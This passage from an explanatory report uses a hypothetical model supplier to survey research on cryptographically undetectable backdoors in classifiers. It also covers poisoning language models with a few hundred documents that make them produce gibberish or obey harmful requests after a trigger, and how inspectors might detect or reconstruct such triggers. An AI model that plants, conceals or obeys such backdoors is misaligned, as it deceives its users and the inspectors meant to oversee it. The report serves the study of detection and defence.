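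Snoogle's backdoor key is a secret list of *d* numbers, most of them zero. Snoogle draws the lists *g*ᵢ from a special distribution that makes the inner product of each *g*ᵢ with the key very close to a whole number plus one half, such as 1.5, 4.5 or −2.5. To activate the backdoor, Snoogle adds the key to the application, which adds each *g*ᵢ's inner product with the key inside the corresponding cosine. The cosine here repeats whenever its argument rises by 1, so a shift of a whole number plus one half reverses its sign.

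A small example has three features with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. The argument is the quantity ⟨*g*ᵢ, *x*⟩ + *b*ᵢ.

| Feature | Weight | Argument | Cosine | Added by the key | New argument | New cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 3.20 | 0.31 | 4.5 | 7.70 | −0.31 |
| 2 | 0.3 | −1.05 | 0.95 | −2.5 | −3.55 | −0.95 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.40 | −0.81 | 1.5 | 1.90 | 0.81 |

The weighted total is about −0.38 before the change, so the classifier denies the loan. Afterwards the total is about +0.38, and the classifier approves it. Every feature has reversed its sign, so the total reverses too, whatever the weights are. Honest training doesn't remove the backdoor because it can choose only the weights. The key can fail only when an application's total is almost exactly zero, because the inner products are very close to a half but not exactly a half. The proof assumes that such applications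 don't occur, and Goldwasser and colleagues note that standard methods for finding adversarial examples could change the decision on them anyway.

With honest random numbers, the inner product of *g*ᵢ with the key could fall anywhere between two whole numbers. If each *g*ᵢ is plotted as a point in space, the honest points form a round cloud. Snoogle's points form a cloud of the same overall shape, but they lie in thin parallel layers inside it. Cryptographers call this distribution "Gaussian pancakes". The layers are visible only to somebody looking almost exactly edge-on. From other directions they blur into an ordinary bell curve.

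An inspector has almost no chance of finding the secret direction by guessing. Suppose the key has 100 nonzero entries and the inspector already knows which ones they are. The construction gives the key a length of 2√100 = 20, so neighboring layers are one twentieth of a standard deviation apart. Viewed from three degrees off the secret direction, the layers blur together completely. In 100 dimensions, the chance that a random direction is within three degrees of the secret one is below 10^-120.

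Full disclosure therefore gives the inspector evidence of the backdoor. With unlimited computing power, an inspector could search all directions and find the layers. Anyone who learned the key could confirm the backdoor in a fraction of a second by computing the key's inner product with every *g*ᵢ. If all 1,200 results had fractional parts very close to .5, chance would not be a plausible explanation.

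Snoogle has to tell only one lie, that it drew its random numbers from an ordinary bell curve. It can use the bank's data and run exactly the code the bank specified, even a version designed to resist adversarial examples. It can also reveal the random numbers, and the proof still holds. If the bank repeats the training with those numbers, it will get the same classifier, and the match will seem reassuring. To catch the lie, a check would have to establish where the numbers came from, for instance by letting the bank supply them.

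### Why the layers are hard to find

The proof has to rule out every efficient method, not only the crude one of guessing directions. It does this by connecting the layers to a problem called learning with errors. *TAPAS* (2025), a collection of datasets for the problem, describes it as recovering a secret list of numbers from noisy inner products. For example, suppose the secret is (3, 5) and we keep only remainders after division by 17. The list (2, 7) gives 2 × 3 + 7 × 5 = 41, which leaves a remainder of 7, and a small random error might change that to 8. The solver sees (2, 7) and 8, along with many similar pairs. Two such equations would usually be enough to find the secret with school algebra if there were no errors. With hundreds of unknowns, though, the algebra combines the errors until they hide the secret.

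Continuous learning with errors, which Joan Bruna and colleagues introduced in 2021, replaces the whole numbers with Gaussian ones. The solver gets Gaussian lists *y*, each with the fractional part of a number *z*. This number equals γ⟨*y*, *s*⟩ plus a small error, where *s* is the secret direction and γ sets how close together the layers are. The solver must distinguish these pairs from ones in which the fractional part is random. Snoogle's lists are, in effect, those for which the fractional part is close to one half.

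For the proof, suppose an inspector has an efficient method for recognizing backdoored classifiers. A cryptographer who wanted to know whether a batch of lists was layered or ordinary could use the lists as the *g*ᵢ, train a classifier on top in the normal way and show it to the inspector. The inspector's verdict would reveal which kind of lists they were, so detecting the backdoor is at least as hard as telling layered lists from ordinary ones. This holds even if the inspector is given the training data, because the cryptographer has that data too.

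Telling the lists apart is at least as hard as certain lattice problems. One is to approximate the length of the shortest step between two points of a many-dimensional grid. Oded Regev established the first link of this kind in 2005, in a paper now online as *On Lattices, Learning with Errors, Random Linear Codes, and Cryptography* (2024). He proved that an efficient solution to learning with errors would give a quantum algorithm for these problems on every lattice, even the hardest. Bruna and colleagues proved the same for the continuous version. An inspector who could reliably find Snoogle's backdoor would therefore have made a major discovery about lattices.

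In August 2026, a draft paper made cryptographers worry about that assumption by claiming a fast quantum algorithm for a related problem. The alarm lasted about a week, and then the claim appeared to be wrong, according to the show notes of Security Cryptography Whatever's *AI Lattice Proofs with Chris Peikert*. Cryptographers have also found slightly faster attacks on structured lattices with ordinary computers, using OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about the difficulty of logic problems. CIRG mentions these attacks in a footnote. The attacks don't threaten the backdoor proof, which concerns lattices in general and would fail only if somebody found a polynomial-time method.

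A real quantum breakthrough would undermine the quantum assumption behind the original proof, but an inspector would presumably need a large quantum computer to benefit from it. The proof may no longer need that assumption. Collins and colleagues cite a 2022 result that links the continuous problem to lattice problems that are hard for ordinary computers.

### Trying it on a small network

In September 2026 Collins and colleagues published a working version of the white-box backdoor, written with two standard Python libraries. In their main experiment, the network had 1,200 features, and the key changed ten of the 64 numbers in each input. The backdoored classifier was right 68.8 percent of the time, and a clean one 68.4 percent. With their first settings, the key flipped 87 percent of decisions. They traced the failures to inner products that were too far from one half, and after they corrected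 this, the key flipped at least 99.8 percent of decisions.

They then compared the backdoored classifier with a clean one, using three statistical tests on the random weights and three on the outputs. None of the tests found a significant difference. The main tests also found none in nine other settings, with inputs of up to 128 numbers.

This is good evidence that the backdoor works and that routine statistical checks miss it, but much weaker evidence that the backdoor is hard to find. The tests looked for general departures from a bell curve, and Collins and colleagues did not try a search designed to find layers. They also caution that their networks may be too small for the underlying problem to be hard. The theorem does not settle this either, because it describes what happens as the key grows but gives no key size at which a backdoor becomes safe from inspectors.

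The classifier was already fragile, since a random fake key flipped about 49 percent of its decisions in the experiment. An applicant who tried a few random changes of that kind would probably have got an approval without paying Snoogle. The real key made the result reliable, which matters to somebody who can submit only one application.

Using this backdoor carries a risk that the signature version avoids. Activate adds the same key every time, so anyone who has one application before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the key. They can then doctor any application or prove that the backdoor exists. A customer who carelessly shared both versions could therefore expose the backdoor, even though white-box access can't. Collins and colleagues suggest that the repeated change might also show up as a pattern in the bank's stored applications, even without an original to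 compare.

### A parallel result from sparse PCA

Goldwasser and colleagues outline a similar backdoor for another simple network, which uses ReLU features. The network computes the inner product of the input with each random list *g*ᵢ and applies a ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. It then averages the results and approves the loan if the average exceeds a threshold.

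The planter again changes only the random numbers. The lists vary slightly more along one secret direction than along the others, and that direction involves only a few of the input's entries. Adding a multiple of it to an application spreads the inner products more widely. The ReLU discards the negative ones, so a wider spread raises the average, which can push it over the threshold. Lengthening the input in any direction would raise the average even in an honest network, but the secret direction raises it more. This backdoor can only change "deny" to "approve", which is the change Snoogle's customers want.

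Finding such a direction is a case of sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA). Ordinary PCA finds the directions in which data vary the most. Here the extra variation is too small to stand out, and the inspector would have to find the few entries that share it.

The evidence that this is hard comes from a puzzle about networks of acquaintances. Suppose there are 10,000 people, and a coin flip for each pair decides whether they know each other. The largest group in which everyone knows everyone else will have only about 20 members. Someone then secretly picks 60 people and introduces them all to one another. This group, called a planted clique, is far too large to be a coincidence, but nobody knows an efficient way to find it. According to *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026), decades of work have produced no polynomial-time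 method for finding cliques much smaller than the square root of the number of people, which is 100 here. Several broad families of algorithms provably fail.

Cryptographers have started to rely on the conjecture. *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (2026) builds public-key encryption on it and a second assumption. But the conjecture gives a planter less protection than lattices do. An inspector can find a planted clique by checking every group of nodes slightly larger than the largest clique expected by chance, which takes only a little more than polynomial time. For the best-studied lattice problems without special structure, the known attacks take exponential time.

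### What the theorems do not claim

A white-box inspector may well find the signature backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature check, which would look out of place in a loan classifier. In an appendix, they show that a lattice-based signature check fits into a network of only four layers, so it would add little to a large model and might look fairly natural there. They could not prove that it would escape notice. An inspector who found the check would know that the model had a backdoor but still couldn't produce a trigger, because the signing key isn't in the model.

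The white-box theorems cover only two methods of training simple networks, both of which leave the random first layer unchanged. Most neural networks start from random weights and then adjust all of them, and the paper leaves open whether a white-box undetectable backdoor could survive such training. Its broader conclusion, that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard assumptions, is therefore a conjecture for white-box inspectors beyond those two cases.

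The theorems also do not show that any model in use contains such a backdoor, or how many developers would want to plant one. They do not rule out defenses that make a backdoor useless without finding it, and the paper proposes one that averages the model's output over slightly altered copies of each input.

The best backdoor for Snoogle would combine the strengths of both constructions, so that white-box inspectors could not detect it and a captured trigger would not help anyone make another. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a natural training method could hide such a backdoor.

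## How far the proofs reach into models in use

A proof that a backdoor is undetectable compares backdoored models with honest models that the researchers choose. It applies to models in use only if honest suppliers deliver models like the chosen ones. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers extended the results of Goldwasser and colleagues to deeper and more realistic networks, often by choosing an unusual kind of honest model.

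### Honest models that are scrambled too

Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, built a backdoor that white-box inspectors cannot detect and for which a captured trigger doesn't help anyone make another. The 2022 constructions had these two properties only separately. The backdoor works for neural networks of any depth, whatever the training method. But the proof assumes that honest developers obfuscate their models before release, which means rewriting them so that they behave the same but nobody can understand how they work.

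The proof uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees that if two programs of the same size give the same output on every input, no efficient method can tell their obfuscated versions apart. The honest developer trains a network, converts it into a circuit of simple logical operations, obfuscates the circuit and converts the result back into a network. The dishonest developer does the same, but adds a secret check to the circuit before obfuscating it.

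The check uses a pseudorandom generator, a function that stretches a short secret seed into a longer number that looks random. The circuit stores one such number, and an input passes the check only if it contains the seed that produces it. Suppose seeds have 128 bits and stored numbers have 256. If the stored number were truly random, the chance that any seed produces it would be at most 2^-128. Almost certainly, then, no input would pass the check, and the circuit would behave exactly like one without it, so obfuscation would make the two indistinguishable. An inspector can't efficiently tell a truly random number from one that a seed produced, and so can't efficiently tell a circuit with a check that some input passes from a circuit with no check. An added signature check prevents anyone from turning captured triggers into new ones.

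Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical, and this form of obfuscation is still far too slow for networks in use. An obfuscated network would stand out today, and the bank could refuse one from Snoogle with almost no harm to honest suppliers. Developers might have honest reasons to obfuscate, however, such as protecting trade secrets or personal details in the training data. If obfuscation became fast enough for practical use and developers adopted it to protect their weights, the theorem would start to apply, and an inspector would learn little more from white-box access than from black-box access.

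### Ordinary image classifiers with added noise

In May 2026, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues came much closer to practice with *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*. They started with trained image classifiers of the kind anyone can download from a public repository: a small convolutional network, the larger ResNet-18, and a Vision Transformer, which processes a picture as a sequence of patches. In each, an encoder turns the picture into a list of numbers, and fully connected layers turn that list into a category. The backdoor changes only the fully connected layers. It adds a faint pattern along a secret direction that involves only a few of the numbers, and covers the pattern with Gaussian noise. Distinguishing the pattern plus noise from noise alone is a sparse PCA problem, like the one behind the 2022 backdoor for ReLU networks.

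On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, the trigger produced the planter's chosen category in 93.5 percent of cases for ResNet-18 and in more than 99 percent for the other two networks. On German traffic signs, which come in 43 categories, it succeeded in 61 to 75 percent of cases, and results varied widely between runs.

The team then tried three published detectors, which look for a backdoor by reconstructing a possible trigger. For each detector, the team measured the gap between the share of backdoored models it flagged and the share of clean ones. A perfect detector would have a gap of 1, and the average was 0.12. Even that probably overstates the detectors' performance, because each setting had only ten backdoored and ten clean models, and the team counted negative gaps as positive. Under those conditions, a detector that flagged a third of all models at random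 would show an average gap of about 0.17. The best single result came from UNICORN, which flagged five of the ten backdoored Vision Transformers trained on traffic signs and none of the clean ones. On CIFAR-10 it flagged only one in ten.

The theorem covers every efficient detector, not only the three existing ones tested, but its weakness is the choice of honest models for comparison. The networks studied in 2022 had random first layers, so there was a natural population of honest models. A finished classifier has one fixed set of weights, and nobody knows how to describe the population it came from. Choudhary and colleagues therefore defined their honest population as the original weights plus the same noise, without the pattern.

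They argue that this choice does not weaken their result. The noise is small enough to leave the classifier's decisions almost unchanged. In their experiments, the original and the noisy copy gave the same label to 97.2 to almost 100 percent of pictures. A noisy copy of a clean model is therefore also clean, and any sound detector should pass it. But a detector that passes noisy copies must also pass the backdoored models, because it can't tell the two apart.

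Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) object in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that the noisy copies are no longer a naturally occurring population. If no honest supplier adds noise to finished weights, the bank doesn't have to tell plain noise from noise with a pattern. It can reject both without rejecting any model that an honest supplier would send.

The bank would still have to recognize the noise. If it had the original weights, for example because Snoogle had adapted a public model, it could easily find the changes by subtracting one set from the other. Without the originals, the noise could be hard to recognize, because trained weights look irregular anyway. The theorem doesn't address this question, and the detector tests compared backdoored models only with noisy copies. The guarantee is strong against detectors that judge a model by its behavior, which the noise barely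 affects, but much weaker against a buyer who refuses weights with unexplained noise. If honest suppliers began adding such noise for another reason, such as privacy, its presence would no longer be a good reason to refuse the weights.

A cruder test, checking accuracy, might catch some of these models. ResNet-18 normally read house numbers correctly 94.3 percent of the time, and the noisy copies did equally well, but the backdoored versions averaged 85.2 percent. The clean models' scores varied by only about 0.3 points between runs, so anyone who knew ResNet-18's usual accuracy would have reason to suspect the backdoored versions. The drop doesn't contradict the theorem, which describes what happens as the layers grow wider and gives no width at which detection becomes hard. The Vision Transformers are the more convincing demonstration because they lost at most 1.4 points.

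### Strengthening what the network has learned

Eggen and colleagues avoid the added noise and compare their backdoored models with ordinary trained ones, but they give up the proof to do so. Any network that distinguishes ships from trucks has learned a direction in its internal numbers that separates the two. Their backdoor strengthens such a direction near the output, so that a trigger more reliably makes the network classify a ship as a truck. They conjecture that an inspector could not distinguish a direction strengthened this way from one that happened to become strong in training.

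The researchers tested ResNet-18 and a Vision Transformer on CIFAR-10 and three sets of medical images. Across 16 pairs of categories, the triggers worked 85 to 100 percent of the time, and Neural Cleanse, one of the three detectors in the other study, found none of the backdoors. But the same triggers often worked on clean models too. For ships and trucks on ResNet-18, the backdoor raised the trigger's success rate from 33 to 93 percent. For cars and trucks on the Vision Transformer, it raised the rate only from 91 to 95 percent, so that trigger was mostly an ordinary adversarial example. Accuracy fell by between zero and nine points.

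The conjecture seems weaker than the sparse PCA assumption that inspired it. Sparse PCA is hard because the inspector doesn't know the direction, but here the inspector can estimate it, as Eggen and colleagues acknowledge, and ten categories give only 45 pairs to check. The inspector still doesn't know how strong each direction normally is. Eggen and colleagues assume that the inspector has no clean model and can't train one. That is reasonable for a small bank, or for a language model that is very expensive to train, but much less so for a regulator inspecting a ResNet-18, since the team needed only five passes through the data to adapt each network.

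### The 2022 construction in ordinary code

The random Fourier features backdoor doesn't have the comparison problem, because its honest model is the one the standard method produces. Collins and colleagues also used their working version of the backdoor to test whether it becomes easier to detect when the key changes more of the input's numbers, from 8 to 50 percent. Their statistical tests showed no trend.

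As a control, Collins and colleagues ran the same tests on two clean models and again found no difference. The tests therefore raised no false alarms on these models, but this doesn't show that they would detect a real backdoor. Building the backdoor with ordinary software removed one practical obstacle for anyone who wants to plant one, but the construction still applies only to a method that few modern models use.

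### When unlimited computing doesn't help

In July 2026, *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, by Andrej Bogdanov, Alon Rosen and Neekon Vafa, extended the white-box results to deep networks and gave a stronger guarantee that the backdoor stays hidden. Their backdoor is statistically undetectable, which means that the populations of honest and backdoored networks are so alike that even an inspector with unlimited computing power has only a small advantage in telling which one a network came from.

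The theorem has three conditions:

- The first layer multiplies the input by a table of random Gaussian numbers that training never changes, and it turns *n* input numbers into a smaller number *m*.
- The remaining layers roughly preserve distances, so a small difference going in cannot become a huge one coming out, or the reverse.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as the brightness values of pixels.

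This backdoor makes two very different inputs produce almost the same output, rather than flipping a decision. That could do damage in a system that matches pictures, for instance by making it treat two unrelated photographs as near copies. The key is a list of *n* entries, each +1 or −1. The planter draws the random table so that the key almost cancels out in every row. Adding the key to a picture then changes every pixel but hardly changes the first layer's output.

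An inspector with unlimited computing power could find a list that cancels out like this, but would find one in an honest model too. With 784 inputs there are 2^784 possible lists, so some nearly cancel by chance. The planter's only advantage is knowing one of them. The only remaining trace of the backdoor is that random tables with more such lists are slightly more common among backdoored models.

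Bogdanov and colleagues proved that this trace gives any inspector an advantage of at most about √(*m*/*n*), ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. The advantage is the difference between the chance of flagging a backdoored model and the chance of flagging an honest one. They demonstrated the backdoor on small pictures of clothing, with *m* = 256 and *n* = 784, so the bound is 0.57 before those factors. An inspector with that advantage would guess right 79 percent of the time, so the theorem guarantees very little hiding at this size.

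They also describe an efficient test whose advantage is of the same order. The inspector squares every number in the table and adds the results. At the demonstration size, an honest table should give about 200,704, with a standard deviation of 634, and a backdoored one about 256 less. With one model, the inspector would be right about 58 percent of the time. But a regulator with a hundred models that Snoogle trained separately, either all honest or all backdoored, could add their totals and be right about 98 percent of the time.

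The formula falls to 0.01 only when the input is 10,000 times as long as the first layer's output. A color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, and the first layer would have to reduce them to 15, leaving the rest of the network very little information about the photograph.

The second condition also excludes most classifiers. A layer that reduces a picture to one of ten categories discards most of the differences between pictures, so it can't preserve distances. The demonstration therefore used a network that turns pictures into lists of numbers for other programs to compare. With a simple classifier on top, it identified the clothing correctly about 89 percent of the time, against at most 84 percent for purely linear models. A model can therefore meet the conditions and still be useful. The bank's loan classifier, which has only two outputs, wouldn't meet the conditions.

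### How much the key is worth

Hiding a backdoor is pointless if everyone else can do the same thing without the key. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore measure a backdoor's strength. They take the smallest difference in output that an efficient outsider can produce between two inputs, and divide it by the largest difference that remains when the planter adds the key to an input. The key gives its holder extra power only if the result is above 1. For their construction, the strength is at least roughly

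2^(*n*/*m*) / (√(*nm*) × *β*)

where *β* is at least 1 and measures how unevenly the later layers stretch distances. With *n* = 10,000, *m* = 100 and *β* close to 1, this is about 10^27, ignoring constant factors. With the sizes in the demonstration, it is about 0.02, so the theorem does not guarantee that the key is worth anything there.

Experiments by Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that much stronger keys are possible in small networks. In tables with 100 columns and 10 to 30 rows, the planted key left a remainder hundreds of millions of times smaller than any that three search methods found. But a key that strong would almost never exist in an honest table, so an inspector with unlimited computing could recognize the backdoor by finding the key. A planter who uses such a strong key at these sizes therefore loses the statistical guarantee. Bogdanov and colleagues think that efficient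 inspectors might still fail to detect the backdoor, but they leave the question open.

By the same measure, the lattice backdoor of 2022 has a strength below 1. Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn noticed that anyone can efficiently produce stronger adversarial examples for that model than the key provides. The theorem about hiding still holds, so an inspector would still miss the backdoor, but Snoogle's customers could change the model's decisions without buying the key. This fits the experiment by Collins and colleagues, in which a random fake key flipped about half of the decisions.

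### Proving who trained a model

An honest developer can use the same mathematics to prove a model's origin. Suppose a company finds a competitor selling what looks like its model. Under the conditions in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, the company can reveal a key that it hid in the first layer. A judge runs the model once on an input of zeros and once on the key, and checks that the outputs are nearly the same. If the lattice assumption holds, nobody else could have found such a key efficiently. Once the key is public, the company can't use it as proof again, but a zero-knowledge proof would let it show that it has the key without revealing it. Either way, the key is evidence of who set up the training, but not of what data was used.

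In *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025) attach a digital signature check to an image classifier. An image activates the check if it carries a valid signature in the finest details of its pixels. The owner can use the check to watermark the model, admit only authorized users, or find out which customer leaked a copy. The watermark survives further training because it is separate from the network's weights. But the proof that it stays hidden assumes that outsiders have only black-box access, and a thief who has copied the whole model could look for the check and remove it.

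These uses complicate an inspector's work. If the bank found a signature check in its classifier, Snoogle could say it was a watermark. The watermark of Ngo and colleagues also changes the model's answers on chosen inputs, so the bank couldn't tell from the mechanism alone whether Snoogle's claim was true. The bank would have more reason to believe Snoogle if Snoogle had declared the watermark before delivery.

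### Large language models

| Work | Models | Assumption | Honest model for comparison | Large language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Any neural network, once obfuscated | Indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions | An obfuscated model | Covered, under an extra assumption |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Image classifiers ending in fully connected layers | Sparse PCA | The trained model plus noise | Open |
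| Eggen and colleagues | ResNet-18 and Vision Transformer | Their own conjecture, without a proof | An ordinary trained model | Suggested but not tested |
| Collins and colleagues | Random Fourier features | Lattice problems | The standard random features | Not covered |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | None for hiding; lattice problems for strength | The same network with an ordinary random layer | Not covered |

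Only Kalavasis and colleagues have a white-box result for language models, and it requires the honest language model to be obfuscated too. A planter also can't change a word by a tiny amount, as they can a pixel, so the result assumes a method for hiding a code in a prompt without changing its apparent meaning. The paper's example uses deliberate typing errors, where a normal spelling stands for 0 and a common misspelling for 1. A 128-bit code would then need 128 suitable words, about 64 of them misspelled, which a reader would surely notice. A better method might exist, but the proof only assumes one. Kalavasis and colleagues also leave open whether a captured trigger would help someone make another.

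Eggen and colleagues briefly describe a different approach from 2024, in which Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic functions into the weights of transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to hide a backdoor. No efficient inspector can trigger the backdoor, even with white-box access. But the construction does not achieve full white-box undetectability, so an inspector might notice something odd without being able to find out what it does.

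Language models in use don't meet the conditions of the other theorems. Developers train the first layer along with the rest, so it is neither fixed nor random. Choudhary and colleagues' theorem about hiding doesn't depend on the task, but they leave open whether a working trigger exists when the input is text. So nobody has proved whether an ordinary language model, released unchanged after training, can hide a backdoor from every efficient white-box inspector.

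The proofs apply more clearly to a model behind an interface. The 2022 signature argument was about classifiers, but it extends easily to chatbots because a prompt has room for a 512-bit signature. A company could run the signature check on its own servers, and nobody who only sends prompts could find it. Most customers of commercial language models can only send prompts.

### If an assumption fails

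The proofs would not all fail together. A fast method for general lattice problems would invalidate the proof for the 2022 Fourier features backdoor. The backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues would stay hidden, because its concealment does not depend on any problem being hard to solve, but its planter would no longer be the only one able to use it. Anyone could then find colliding inputs in both honest and backdoored models, so finding them would still not tell an inspector whether a model had a planted backdoor. A fast method for sparse PCA would remove the guarantee for the image classifiers of Choudhary and colleagues.

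Events in 2026 have made such failures easier to imagine. In July, Bogdanov and colleagues wrote that neural networks had not compromised any standardized cryptographic method and that nobody expected them to. Five months later, Anthropic and OpenAI announced findings about internet cryptography. Neither these findings nor Anthropic's separate results on lattices broke the general lattice problems that the backdoor proofs rely on. The assumption that those problems are hard still stands, but we have less reason than a year ago to treat it as permanent.

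Sparse PCA and planted clique are harder to judge. The major encryption standards don't depend on either, so weaknesses in internet cryptography are not direct evidence about them. The companies' undisclosed methods might still include a better algorithm for one of these problems. The planted-clique algorithms published in 2026 improve the search for groups whose size is about the square root of the population, but they don't find the much smaller groups that the conjecture concerns.

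Sparse PCA was already the weaker protection for a planter, and Choudhary and colleagues prove only that an inspector's advantage shrinks toward zero, not how fast. Of the backdoors with a white-box proof, theirs also comes closest to the models people download. Someone who wants to protect buyers of such models might therefore do better to work on sparse PCA at the layer sizes in use than to wait for a breakthrough on lattices.

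## What disclosure of training data can show

Every backdoor with a white-box proof requires control over a model's random numbers or weights, but outsiders can usually tamper only with the training data. Publishing that data can expose their backdoors only if somebody can recognize the poisoned records.

### Summaries, source lists and complete data

Developers can disclose training data at different levels of detail. A public summary, which EU and Californian law require, gives the types of data, rough amounts and main sources. A source list names every website, archive and supplier. Complete data includes every record exactly as the model received it, in the order used in training. The order matters because training on the same records in a different order produces different weights.

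Few developers go that far. One exception is Pythia, a family of language models whose developers published enough for others to repeat the training exactly, including the code and copies of the weights from many stages. Souly, Rando and colleagues used this material in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) to restart one Pythia model's training from the halfway point and watch a backdoor form.

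### A few hundred poisoned documents

In their main experiments, Souly and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents were not enough, but with 250, models of every size learned the backdoor, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must poison a fixed percentage of the data, which would have made large models much harder to poison.

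The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000. Their share of the largest training set was

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016 percent.

That is about one page in 2,000 books of 300 pages each.

A summary of training data by source cannot reveal a few hundred documents planted by an attacker. If the attacker put them on a new website, the site would probably be too small to rank in the top 10 percent of domains that the EU's template covers. A full source list would include the site, but perhaps among millions of others.

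The attacker might instead edit a site that every developer uses. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's tokens, which would poison about 0.27 percent of a public training set. In a set of 260 billion tokens, that would be about 700 million tokens, more than 1,600 times what the gibberish backdoor needed. The source list would include Wikipedia whether or not anyone had done this. The list would become useful if someone later exposed a poisoned site and other developers wanted to know which models to recheck.

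An inspector with the complete data has the poisoned documents, but finding them by reading at random would be impractical. If ordinary documents were as long as the poisoned ones, the largest training set would hold about 155 million documents, and an inspector would have to read about 1.9 million of them for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the 250 poisoned ones. At a minute each, that would take about 15 years of full-time work. Software would do much better in this case, because each poisoned document contained hundreds of random tokens.

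Souly and colleagues also point out that the attacker has to choose the documents before the defender inspects them, and that the defender can use any method. Publishing the training data makes the defender's advantage last. Someone who hears about a suspicious phrase in 2030 could search a 2026 training set for it, even if nobody had thought to look for it before.

The figure of 250 may not apply to finished commercial models, because Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted this early survives the later training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant. In a separate experiment, they made a Pythia model switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text slowly weakened that backdoor. In fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller data set, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share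 of the data. When the team taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to obey harmful requests after a trigger, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

### Learning the trigger rule from examples

The planter may have chosen a trigger rule so complicated that an inspector could not work it out from any number of examples. Captured triggers are of little use against the signature backdoor, for instance. But Kaneko proved that a planter who works only through the labels of training data cannot get comparable protection.

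The planter has a secret rule *V*, where *V*(*x*) = 1 if the input *x* is a trigger and *V*(*x*) = 0 if it isn't. The planter applies the rule to a sample of inputs, pairs the triggers with a bad response and pairs the other inputs with normal responses. The rule affects training only through these pairings. The network's layout, its starting weights and the other random numbers have nothing to do with it. The argument then takes three steps:

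1. If the backdoor works, the trained model gives the bad response to nearly all triggers and to few other inputs, including inputs that were not in the sample.
2. Anyone who knows the bad response can therefore use the model to apply the rule, by entering an input and checking whether the bad response comes out. So the training procedure, together with this check, turns labeled examples of *V* into a good approximation of *V*. Computer scientists call such a procedure a learner for *V*.
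3. An inspector with as many labeled examples as the planter used can run the same procedure and get an equally good approximation.

If the backdoor misses a share ε₁ of triggers and misfires on a share ε₀ of other inputs, the inspector's version of the rule is wrong on a share

ε₁ × Pr[*V*(*x*) = 1] + ε₀ × Pr[*V*(*x*) = 0],

which is never more than the larger of the two error rates.

The backdoor works only if training can learn its rule efficiently, and if the rule is that easy to learn, the inspector can learn it too. Adding a secret key doesn't help the planter, because a white-box inspector can see a key that arrives with the input, and a key in the weights can have got there only through the labels.

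Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, the planter multiplied each of the 16 numbers by a secret weight, added the results, and took the remainder after division by 1,024. The list was a trigger if that remainder was at least 512. Learning the hard rule is a variant of learning with errors, the problem behind the Fourier features backdoor. The planter and the inspector got the same number of examples and fine-tuned the same kind of model. With 10,000 triggers, they applied the rules to new lists with the following accuracy, where guessing would give 50 percent:

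| Model | Easy rule: planter | Easy rule: inspector | Hard rule: planter | Hard rule: inspector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91% | 91% | 51% | 48% |
| Llama-3-8B | 89% | 86% | 50% | 51% |
| Mistral-7B | 86% | 85% | 50% | 51% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94% | 93% | 51% | 50% |

The planter's models did not find the hard rule, but they classified 82 to 87 percent of their own training examples correctly because they had memorized them. Sixteen numbers are far too few for cryptographic security, so the result shows that ordinary training fails on such a rule but doesn't rule out other methods.

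In a second experiment, a trigger was any input that contained every string in a secret set of up to ten. The planter and the inspector needed similar numbers of examples to reach 95 percent accuracy, and the planter never needed more than the inspector. Kaneko also tried three published attacks, whose triggers were a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern in the choice of words. In each case, the inspector's accuracy was within two percentage points of the planter's.

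The theorem concerns reconstruction, not detection. It assumes the inspector already has a representative set of triggers, which might come from an investigation after an incident. A bank that had caught three customers with doctored applications would have far fewer examples than the thousands used in these experiments.

Kaneko tested one way of getting examples from the model itself, using software that searches for strings likely to produce the bad response. For rules with one or two strings, these examples worked as well as ones labeled with the true rule. For three to eight strings, the inspector needed more examples, and for ten strings, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. The search also required knowing the bad response in advance, which an inspector with no prior information would not.

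The proof doesn't cover someone who plants a backdoor by using the key to design training inputs that differ from the inputs that will later activate it.

### Finding the poisoned records

Complete training data would partly solve the inspector's shortage of examples. It would include the labeled examples the planter used, and since these were enough to plant the backdoor, they would be enough for the inspector too, but the inspector would still have to pick them out from the rest of the data.

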